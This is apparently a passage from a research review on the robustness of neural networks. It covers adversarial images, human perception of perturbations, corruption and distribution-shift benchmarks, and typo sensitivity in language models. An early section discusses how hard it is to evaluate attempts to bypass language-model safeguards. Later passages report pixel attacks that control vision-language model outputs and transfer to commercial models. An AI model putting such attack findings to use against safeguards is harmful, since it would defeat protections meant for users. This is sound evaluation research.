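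Some progress has survived testing, but it is limited. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones and finds that the accuracy gap has narrowed in recent models but is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, guarantees and the ability to scale to large models.

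### Why language models may be harder still

Researchers at least agree on what counts as a failure when the inputs are images. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an ICML conference paper whose co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, argues that the corresponding research on language models is not making progress, because its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Much of this research concerns attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. An attempt succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer, but harm has no formal definition. There is also no natural perturbation budget, meaning a limit on how much the input may be changed. For pictures, the limit ensures that the correct label stays the same. That reason doesn't apply when a model should never give a certain answer, whatever the question.

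Finding the worst input is also harder for text than for images. Text cannot change by tiny amounts as a pixel value can, so gradients help less, and people still find worse failures than automated searches do. Developers therefore train mainly against attacks they already know.

Researchers often use one language model to judge whether an attack on another succeeded. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss every successful attack that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two teams may be testing different systems under the same name.

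Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions and point to another problem with testing language models. An attack on an image model must be faulty if it fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, because the attacker could substitute a different image. Automated attacks on language models often fail without limits, even when the model has no special defence. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust.

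Rando and colleagues also present four opposing views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally turned from toy problems to real security. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating real weaknesses is useful, but recommend narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work. Another is that preventing certain answers altogether should be easier than getting every label right. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that methods for blocking it inside the model have already failed in tests.

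Other researchers believe that several layers of safeguards and some secrecy may together make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this approach has protected users, but object that it also prevents outsiders from testing the system rigorously.

The last view is that progress is already happening, since newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the worst ones has barely improved. They make a stronger case that progress is hard to measure than that there has been little of it. If tests of language models are as unreliable as they argue, those tests cannot establish that robustness has improved, but they are also weak evidence that it hasn't.

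## Whether people are fooled by the same images

An altered picture can fool a network while a person still sees what was there before, which some take as evidence that networks have not learned human concepts. That evidence is weaker if people make the same mistakes. But researchers who tested this have counted different things as being fooled. In some experiments, people had to choose between two answers, and the perturbation shifted their choices only slightly. In others, people gave a picture the wrong name, as an attacked network does.

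### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed photographs to 38 people for 63 milliseconds each, or 71 in some sessions. A series of random patterns followed each photograph, and people pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", to classify it. At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect is easier to measure. The brain also has little time to use its feedback connections, which the networks in the study lacked.

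The researchers could not compute gradients for a human brain, so they relied on perturbations designed for neural networks transferring to people. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does, then searched for perturbations that fooled all ten at once. Each colour value could change by up to 32 brightness steps, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so people could see the changes. As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the photograph.

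Elsayed and colleagues found that 29 of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs did worse on the attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on them than on the control pictures. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a first experiment with the same numbers of participants, apparently using the same data. It gives an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the attacked pictures than on the control pictures. By comparison, the attacks succeeded 57–89% of the time on two networks that had not been used to make them.

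In a second test by Elsayed and colleagues, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted animal more often than chance. Poor picture quality can't easily explain this, since it wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was statistically significant only when people answered quickly.

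With unlimited time, people generally still named the attacked pictures correctly. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit and found error rates of 13.5% on attacked pictures and 8.9% on control pictures. They suspect that at this strength the perturbation may simply cover parts of the animal that people need to see.

### Slight preferences with unlimited time

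Their main experiments avoided this problem by using fainter perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps. In each of three online experiments, just under 400 people saw two versions of a photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given object. In the third, the object was not in the photograph. For instance, people might see two versions of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to say which looked more like a cat or, in other questions, more like a truck. Someone who always picked the more distorted version would give the same answer to both questions, so distortion alone cannot explain choices that change with the question.

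People followed the perturbation more often than chance in all three experiments, even at 2 brightness steps. But at that size they followed it on only 52% of trials in the third experiment, while a network that had not been used to make the pictures followed it on 85.3%. People would reach 52% if the perturbation decided 4% of their choices and they made the rest at random. The corresponding share for the network is about 71%. Inattention probably explains a little of the difference, because people who aren't looking carefully choose at random.

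People made relatively few errors when they classified single pictures, even at 16 steps. These experiments therefore show a bias in close comparisons but almost no misclassification.

The bias still matters for the rival explanations. Ilyas and colleagues argued that perturbations contain real evidence about the category, and people seem to pick up a little of it. Veerabadran and colleagues likewise conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in photographs. They doubt that the main reason is the networks' structural resemblance to the brain. In a direct comparison, people found a transformer's perturbations more convincing than a convolutional network's, even though only the convolutional network is loosely modelled on the visual system.

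### Guessing what the machine answered

For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 people for eight online experiments. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes surprisingly, and in most of the experiments asked them to guess the machine's answer. Each picture stayed on the screen until the person responded. The first four experiments used 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had bred to fool AlexNet.

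| Pictures | What people chose between | People who beat chance | Pictures on which people beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images | The machine's label and a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Patterned images | The machine's first and second choices | 91% | 71% |
| Patterned images | All 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| Patterned images, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
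| Static | Eight pictures, for a given label | 81% | 100% |
| Perturbed digits | Every digit except the original | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | The machine's label and a random one | 87% | 100% |
| Solid objects with an altered surface | The machine's label and a random one | 83% | 78% |

The percentages are high partly because people only had to beat chance to be counted. In the first experiment, people chose the machine's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the digit experiment, people also could not choose the answer they would naturally give, so the results could not show that anyone had misread a digit.

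Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and pictures. They attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, which the short list of answers made easier. When they controlled for the choice of pictures and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

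Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people could find the gibbon in the panda picture, where the perturbation is spread thinly over every pixel. They also distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one, but a classifier has to choose a label in both cases. Their results suggest that people can often see why a network gave a strange answer. This weakens the claim that such answers are incomprehensible, but it doesn't mean the pictures fool people.

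### Outright mistakes

Harding, Rajivan and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, let people name a handwritten digit freely, with no time limit. One group of 300 was 94.2% accurate on digits from an attack that changes a limited set of pixels, compared with 96.8% on clean digits. A second group of 300 was 82.7% accurate on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, compared with 97.8% on clean digits.

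The larger drop is a real increase in misreadings, but the changes to the digits were not small. Harding and colleagues picked the most heavily altered digits available, and the average change in the second group works out to about 38% of the brightness range per pixel. They did not compare these digits with ones altered by random noise of the same strength, so people may have erred simply because the digits were hard to read.

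Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) report the strongest effect on people, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and offered nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. They made the perturbations with several versions of one network design, some trained normally and others adversarially. The largest L2 budget was 30, or about 20 brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly over the picture.

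Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Perturbations from an adversarially trained network led people to give an answer other than the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit on the size of the change, had no measurable effect. People abandoned the original category about as often when the images were shown for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, so the brief viewing time does not explain the result.

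Perturbations still had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a network of the same robust type. This gap is far smaller than the one for ordinary networks, which supports the hope that adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception.

But it's unclear whether the pictures fooled anyone. If a picture began as a bird and most people now see a dog, "dog" may be the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues could define the right answer as what people say when they have unlimited time, but that doesn't help if those people also see a dog.

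### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels

The same problem affects robustness scores, which rely on the original label staying correct after any perturbation within the budget. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this for their record-holding CIFAR-10 network, which AutoAttack had fooled on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures at 8/255. Three members of the research team labelled these altered pictures and said how confident they were. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can read images, served as a fourth judge.

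A picture counted as valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed anything clear. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network. One picture of a horse, for example, now looked like something else.

The often-quoted figure of about 10% comes from a different calculation. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, then added the average number that people actually got right among the rest. This gives a human accuracy of 90.46%, or 9.5% wrong. The 727 invalid pictures are 7.3% of the test set.

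Some of the human errors had causes other than the attack. The three people's accuracy was 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the clean versions, which implies that they also got at least a tenth of the clean versions wrong. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and these were difficult for the network to classify. The estimate needs a larger test with more independent judges, because these three knew the project.

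If even part of it is right, a perfect score is the wrong target, because a network could reach 100% only by labeling some pictures "horse" where people see another animal. Removing the invalid pictures raises the record holder's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it also raises the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

It also matters mainly for networks that are already robust. In the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations made with ordinary networks barely affected people, so an undefended network's score of zero probably reflects genuine mistakes. Invalid pictures can also enter adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues show one picture of a horse that their training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog, though it was still labeled "horse".

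### Robust networks that still disagree with people

If robust networks are fooled by changes that also change what people see, they might also draw category boundaries where people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with the pictures described earlier, which two robust ImageNet networks classify differently with high confidence. They used two convolutional networks and two transformers, with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3% at 4/255. The pictures showed object-like forms from eight categories, including lion, race car and container ship. Ten people judged each picture by choosing between the two networks' answers, with no time limit.

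These networks matched people's answers only about half the time. The majority answer of the other nine judges matched a person's answer 85.0–86.8% of the time, so confusing pictures do not explain the networks' low agreement with people. Even when people said they were certain, the networks matched them only 48.0–52.6% of the time.

The four networks could not all have matched people well, but one of them could have. In a simulation, a network that shared the average person's preferences matched people at least 85% of the time on pictures designed to expose its flaws, and none of the real networks came close to that rate.

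The 17 other robust networks matched people between 60.7% and 73.2% of the time. Those with higher robust accuracy did not match people significantly more often, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only on images very similar to real photographs, and the generated pictures can be much less similar. A robust network may respond to many of the features people use and still draw the boundary between categories in a different place than people do.

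### How large the gap is

An attacker can compute a network's gradients but not a person's, so comparing people with a network under direct attack exaggerates the difference between them. In the study by Reznik and colleagues, the four networks that matched people about half the time on pictures aimed at those networks matched people 64.6–72.0% of the time on pictures aimed at the other networks. Elsayed and colleagues raised the possibility that people with unlimited time are also highly vulnerable, but to perturbations that nobody yet knows how to find.

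A fairer comparison uses transferred attacks, which are perturbations made without access to the person or network being tested. The gap is still large in this comparison, with the network following a 2-step perturbation 85.3% of the time and people 52%. People are slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that fool ordinary networks, but these patterns rarely change what a person sees. The gap in sensitivity is much smaller for robust networks, though they still disagree with people about categories.

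## Image models and everyday changes to a picture

Most pictures that an image model receives have not been altered by an attacker, but they may be out of focus, obscured by falling snow, or show a chair lying on its side. A high ImageNet score is weak evidence that a model will classify such pictures correctly, because the score is an average and covers only test photographs from the same source as the training photographs.

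### What an average score leaves out

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) define *corruption robustness* as average accuracy over a collection $C$ of everyday changes, such as blur or fog, weighted by how often each occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(\hat{k}(c(x))=y\right)\right].$$

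Robust accuracy, by contrast, is a worst-case measure that counts a photograph as correct only if the model gets every altered version right. It can be much lower than average accuracy, even for a short list of changes. Suppose each photograph has 75 altered versions, and a model gets 99% of all versions right, with its mistakes falling at random. It then gets all 75 versions right for only $0.99^{75}$, or 47%, of the photographs. Real mistakes tend to cluster on difficult photographs, which makes the difference smaller, but an attacker can choose from far more than 75 versions.

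The average itself can also fall when conditions change, because a model may have learned a rule that works only under the old ones.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a *shortcut*. A shortcut does well on standard benchmarks but fails under different conditions. Testing a model on pictures from the same source as its training pictures cannot reveal the shortcut, because it works on those too.

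One of their examples is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random scan with pneumonia higher than a random scan without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

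A pneumonia network trained on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those hospitals, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The network could have achieved much of the higher figure by recognising which hospital a scan came from. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861, and a network trained to identify the hospital from the scan was right more than 99.9% of the time. Within a single hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, the pneumonia network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

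Zech and colleagues then varied the pneumonia rates by choosing which patients to include. When the rates at the two hospitals differed roughly tenfold, results improved on new scans from those hospitals but not on scans from Indiana.

The shortcut seems to have inflated the test score more than it damaged the network. Networks trained at only one of the hospitals did no better in Indiana, with AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756, though these figures are imprecise because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Still, a hospital that bought the network because of its 0.931 test score would have been misled.

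Geirhos and colleagues also use the term "shortcuts" for patterns that people can barely see. These resemble the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, so accidental failures and deliberately induced ones may have partly the same cause.

### Three tests from 2019

Three groups published tests in 2019 that changed the conditions but kept categories that ImageNet models already knew.

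For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of simulated damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. They included noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. Some kinds are harder than others, so each model's errors are divided by those of AlexNet, the network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

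Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks on photographs with 15 kinds of damage at varying severity. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs. On damaged ones, its error rate averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's, a reduction of only about 23%. They found almost no improvement in how well networks withstood damage relative to their clean accuracy.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs with no artificial damage, by repeating the steps that had produced the original ImageNet test set. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers on the same platform to check the labels. Accuracy on the new photographs was still 11–14 percentage points lower, with the best model falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

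Chance cannot explain this, since it would move the score by only about one point. Another suspicion was that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test photographs. In that case, recent models should have gained less on the new set than on the old one. Instead, the scores followed a line on which each extra point on the old set went with 1.11 points on the new one:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

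Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to the original scores. A small difference in how people selected photographs had therefore lowered accuracy by as much as the field had gained in about five years.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues found the largest drop in accuracy, in *ObjectNet*. They had people photograph household objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random. This removed regularities that help models recognize objects, such as chairs usually standing upright in ImageNet photographs. On the 113 categories shared by the two collections, accuracy was 40–45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

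Part of that loss came from clutter around the object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) found that cropping each photograph to the object raised accuracy by 10–15 points over the published figures, which still left a large gap.

### How recent image models score

*DINOv3* (2025) gives results on all three tests for the image model of that name and several competitors. The evaluators left each model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of it, using ImageNet's training photographs.

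| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 33.0 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 77.1% | 69.7% | 31.2 |

For the first three models, the accuracy drop has shrunk to 9–11 points on ObjectNet and 7–8 points on ImageNetV2. Higher overall accuracy explains only part of the improvement. If the 2019 trend line still held, DINOv3 would score 77.9% on ImageNetV2, 3.5 points below its actual result.

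The ImageNet-C column may list plain error rates or error rates as percentages of AlexNet's. Either way, DINOv3 misclassifies at most 19.6% of the damaged photographs. ResNet-50's error rate must have been at least 33%, assuming that damage never lowered AlexNet's error rate.

These gains may not mean that models handle unfamiliar conditions better. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that collections of web pictures already contain blur and compression faults, so ImageNet-C no longer tests anything new for models trained on those collections. They designed six stranger distortions, which caused significant difficulty even for general models such as Gemini and GPT-4o. But the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. This is better evidence of progress than a high ImageNet-C score, because the models' training data is unlikely to have included these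 distortions.

Size alone does not explain the differences between models either. EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters and PEcore about 2 billion, yet PEcore does better on every test in the table. DINOv3 and Web-DINO both have 7 billion, but their ObjectNet scores differ by 9.3 points.

### Perturbations against models that answer questions

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (December 2025), Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos attacked two vision-language models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They ran projected gradient descent with full knowledge of each model, changed only the picture, and counted any wrong answer as a success. The test used 500 questions about ordinary photographs.

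| Largest change to each colour value | LLaVA accuracy | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The losses were probably modest because the attack was weak. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a thorough search should never do worse with a larger one. Yet Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 37.4% as the budget grew from 8/255 to 128/255. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole picture, but LLaVA still answered about half the questions correctly. The lowest possible score is above zero because some questions can be guessed from their wording and the scoring accepted partial matches. But Malik and colleagues reduced a smaller version of LLaVA to 0% at 8/255 in their own tests.

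Fox and colleagues' suggestion that Llama is more robust than LLaVA is unreliable. They base it on Llama losing fewer points at large budgets, but at 8/255 Llama lost 23% of its original accuracy, compared with 10% for LLaVA. Llama's clean score was also far below the 75.2% that its developer, Meta, reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own set-up.

Earlier work found more serious weaknesses. In 2023 Schlarmann and Hein fully controlled the captions that another open model wrote, using pixel changes as small as 1/255. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found in 2024 that neither a larger language model nor sharper input pictures made such systems more robust. Dong and colleagues reported in 2023 that their altered pictures also fooled closed models, succeeding 22% of the time on Google's Bard and 45% on GPT-4V.

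### Distractions that leave the picture clear

Blur and noise make the relevant part of a picture harder to see. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (June 2026) tested models on 506 pictures in which that part stays clear but an added detail could distract the model. The detail is true, easy to see and irrelevant to the question, so the correct answer stays the same. A model can therefore read the picture perfectly and still answer incorrectly because it relies on the added detail.

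The pictures came from existing tests of mathematics, charts and general knowledge. People designed 100 examples, AI systems produced more in the same style, and experts checked every result.

Sun and colleagues compared ordinary models with "reasoning" variants, which developers have trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. The last column gives accuracy with the distraction as a share of accuracy without it.

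| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with a distraction | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, base model | 80.0% | 73.7% | 92.1% |
| Five reasoning variants of Qwen2.5-VL | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 84.4–90.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, base model | 84.8% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, reasoning variant | 85.0% | 81.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 95.6% |

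Three of the five Qwen2.5-VL variants beat the base model on the original pictures, but only one still did so with the distractions. Sun and colleagues also applied ordinary damage, such as blur and noise, to the same 506 pictures. The reasoning variants then kept 1.3 points more of their accuracy than the base models on average, whereas with the distractions they kept 5.0 points less.

Wrong answers also mentioned the added detail more often than correct ones did. For GPT-5, 53.4% of wrong answers mentioned it, compared with 9.1% of correct ones. This fits the idea that the detail misled the model, but does not prove it.

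Some of the differences are small. For Qwen3-VL, the loss amounts to about 6 pictures for the base model and about 20 for the reasoning variant. But all six reasoning variants lost more than their base models. The designers did not optimise the distractions against the models under test, but they could choose details likely to suggest a wrong answer, so the results don't show how often everyday clutter causes mistakes.

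### Whether scale helps more with accidents than with attacks

Ordinary training on huge web collections has probably made photo classifiers better at handling everyday changes. The smallest accuracy loss on ObjectNet is now about a quarter of what it was in 2019. But this training has done little against deliberate perturbations, which reduced the standard CLIP model's accuracy to zero.

Larger web collections probably help models handle everyday changes because they include more photos taken in fog, at odd angles or with bad cameras. They contain no perturbations optimised against the model being trained, since nobody can compute those before the model exists. Adversarial training adds such perturbations, and large models trained that way resist attacks much better. The contents of the training data may therefore matter more than its quantity.

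A defence that fails against deliberate attacks can still help against accidental changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, which attackers had already defeated, made a network's answers considerably more stable under everyday changes to a picture.

Progress against accidental changes is less clear for vision-language models. Sun and colleagues applied 20 kinds of everyday damage to the images in six general tests, which include reading text and charts. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 60.7% for the Qwen2.5-VL base model and from 74.9% to 63.9% for its successor. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because one of the 20 changes removes the picture altogether.

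## Language models and small changes in wording

A language model that answers a question correctly should still answer it correctly after someone mistypes a word, rephrases a sentence or adds an irrelevant remark. Text has no ε to guarantee that a change is small, so researchers need another way to ensure that the right answer stays the same. Most use problems with one checkable answer, often in mathematics. This avoids much of the difficulty that Rando and colleagues describe in deciding what counts as a failure of a model's safeguards.

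### Irrelevant sentences and templates

Many of these tests start from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school math word problems released in 2021. In 2023 Shi and colleagues created a test called GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences to its problems. The additions didn't change the correct answers, but they often caused the models of the time to answer incorrectly.

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for details such as the numbers. Software fills in the blanks and works out the new answer, so one problem yields many variants. The researchers also varied the number of clauses. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, reports that adding a single clause that seemed relevant but wasn't cut accuracy by up to 65%.

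Changing the numbers in a problem tests whether a model has memorised the answer, and adding a clause with an irrelevant number tests whether it uses every number it is given. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that new numbers also change the arithmetic, so a lower score may instead come from a calculation error.

Other early effects were just as large. According to Golsefid's review, changing the order of independent premises lowered accuracy by over 30% in one test, and changing only the formatting shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on one task. But these are worst cases from models that are now old.

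### Typing errors

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested three changes that people make by accident. One replaces a character with its neighbour on the keyboard, turning "explains" into "expkains". Another swaps two adjacent characters, turning "melted" into "meltde". The third adds filler such as "um", which lengthens the question but leaves the original words intact. In the main typo tests, they altered a tenth of the words, with one typo in each.

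Four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The benchmarks were GSM8K; BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage; PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects; and HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text. Both kinds of typo, wrong keys and swaps, lowered the accuracy of every model on every benchmark. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong keys and to 56.9% with swaps, but scored 84.0% with filler. Filler never lowered any model's accuracy by as much as 5 percentage points. With typos in 30% of the words, average accuracy fell from 74% to below 40%, compared with roughly 31% for random guessing.

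*LANTERN* (2026) reports a similar decline for small open models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, as the number of typos rises. It finds no clear pattern on GPQA, a harder test, and no clear link between a model's size and its resistance to typos.

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a commercial model from OpenAI, with its reasoning mode off and on.

| Benchmark | Reasoning off: clean | Wrong keys | Swaps | Reasoning on: clean | Wrong keys | Swaps |
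|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88% | 77% | 87% | 89% | 70% | 86% |
| PIQA | 95% | 79% | 88% | 91% | 83% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 83% | 77% | 86% | 86% | 63% | 78% |
| GSM8K | 97% | 93% | 82% | 96% | 87% | 73% |
| Average | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

They conclude that reasoning makes the model more fragile, apparently because it carries an early misreading through more steps.

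These figures come from only 100 questions per benchmark. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$, or 4 points. The averages cover 400 questions, and the 5.7-point gap between the two modes under wrong keys is about twice its standard error if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so a real difference is likely but not certain. PIQA shows the opposite pattern, with wrong keys lowering scores by 16 points without reasoning and 8 with it. Zhu and colleagues did not test filler on GPT-5.4, so the contrast between typos and filler applies only to the open models.

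Another of their results is a reason for caution. In tests of the same size, wrong-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's score on BoolQ by 11 points, but lowered the score of Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, by about 1. It is hard to see why the stronger model would be so much worse at reading the same kind of typo.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most research on typos uses English. People usually type Japanese or Chinese through software that converts what they enter into characters, so a slip can produce the wrong character instead of a misspelt word. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on Chinese mathematics problems in which they had replaced characters with their neighbours in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters on computers. The model's accuracy fell from 94% to 64%, but these replacements don't resemble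 the mistakes people make when typing Chinese.

### How a typo changes what the model receives

Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The lists of the four open models have between about 33,000 and 256,000 entries. A common word such as "explains" is often a single token. The misspelling "expkains" is unlikely to be on the list, so the software splits it into shorter pieces, perhaps "exp", "k" and "ains". The model has learned much less about this sequence of pieces than about the usual token. Filler such as "um" doesn't cause this problem, because it is familiar and the other words stay whole.

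Zhu and colleagues then measured how typos affect *attention*, the calculation by which a model draws on other tokens when it processes the current one. For each token $i$, the model gives every token $j$ up to that point a weight $A_{ij}$, and the weights add up to 1. If $C$ is the set of tokens damaged by typos, their share of the attention is

$$\text{diversion}_i = \sum_{j\in C} A_{ij}.$$

This share averaged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 31% in Qwen3.5-9B when a tenth of the words contained swaps, and it stayed below 2.5% with filler. In one GSM8K problem, typos lengthened the text from 48 to 63 tokens, and the damaged tokens received 67% of the attention. The model answered 4, a number copied from the text, instead of the correct 14.

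Broken words take more tokens, so the harm could come from the added length. To test this, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B five versions of the same 500 GSM8K problems:

| Version | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 69.4% |
| With filler | 63 | 68.6% |
| With neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
| With wrong keys | 62 | 64.2% |
| With swaps | 62 | 68.2% |

This control gives the explanation little support. Wrong keys did more damage than padding of the same length, as the explanation predicts, but by only 10 problems. Swaps broke up the words just as much as wrong keys but did less damage than padding. The losses were also far smaller than in the main tests, where the same model fell from 69.8% to 51.8% with wrong keys and to 42.0% with swaps.

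A statistical analysis supports it better. The analysis covered 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in how badly typos had broken up the words was associated with 1.9 times the odds of a wrong answer, compared with 1.3 times for the same increase in either added length or diverted attention.

Broken-up words are not always harmful, though. Zhu and colleagues also imitated the mistakes that software makes when it reads scanned print. These mistakes broke up the words in GSM8K more than swaps did, but Llama-3.3-70B still scored 91%, compared with 95% on clean problems and 79% with swaps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning mistakes produce pieces familiar to the model.

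### Restoring the attention and the tokens

When Zhu and colleagues reduced the model's attention to unusual tokens, accuracy fell by up to 31 points on GSM8K. The model apparently needs the damaged tokens to reconstruct the intended words, so they are not only a distraction.

Their main experiment ran each model on a clean GSM8K problem and on the same problem with swaps. Into the second run they copied the attention pattern from the clean run, the clean embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model), or both. They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

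$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy after copying} - \text{accuracy with swaps}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy with swaps}}.$$

| Model | Accuracy lost to swaps | Recovery with clean attention | With clean embeddings | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 points | −41% | 56% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 points | −25% | 25% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 points | −59% | −27% | 45% |
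| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 points | −164% | 21% | −50% |

Copying both restored about 24 of the 34 points of accuracy Llama had lost (71%), but did not measurably help Qwen. Copying only the attention lowered accuracy further in all four models, though Mistral's drop could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues explain that the model then draws on the right positions, but the damaged tokens are still there. The estimates are rough because each test had only 100 problems. The 95% interval for Llama's 71% runs from 41% to 103%.

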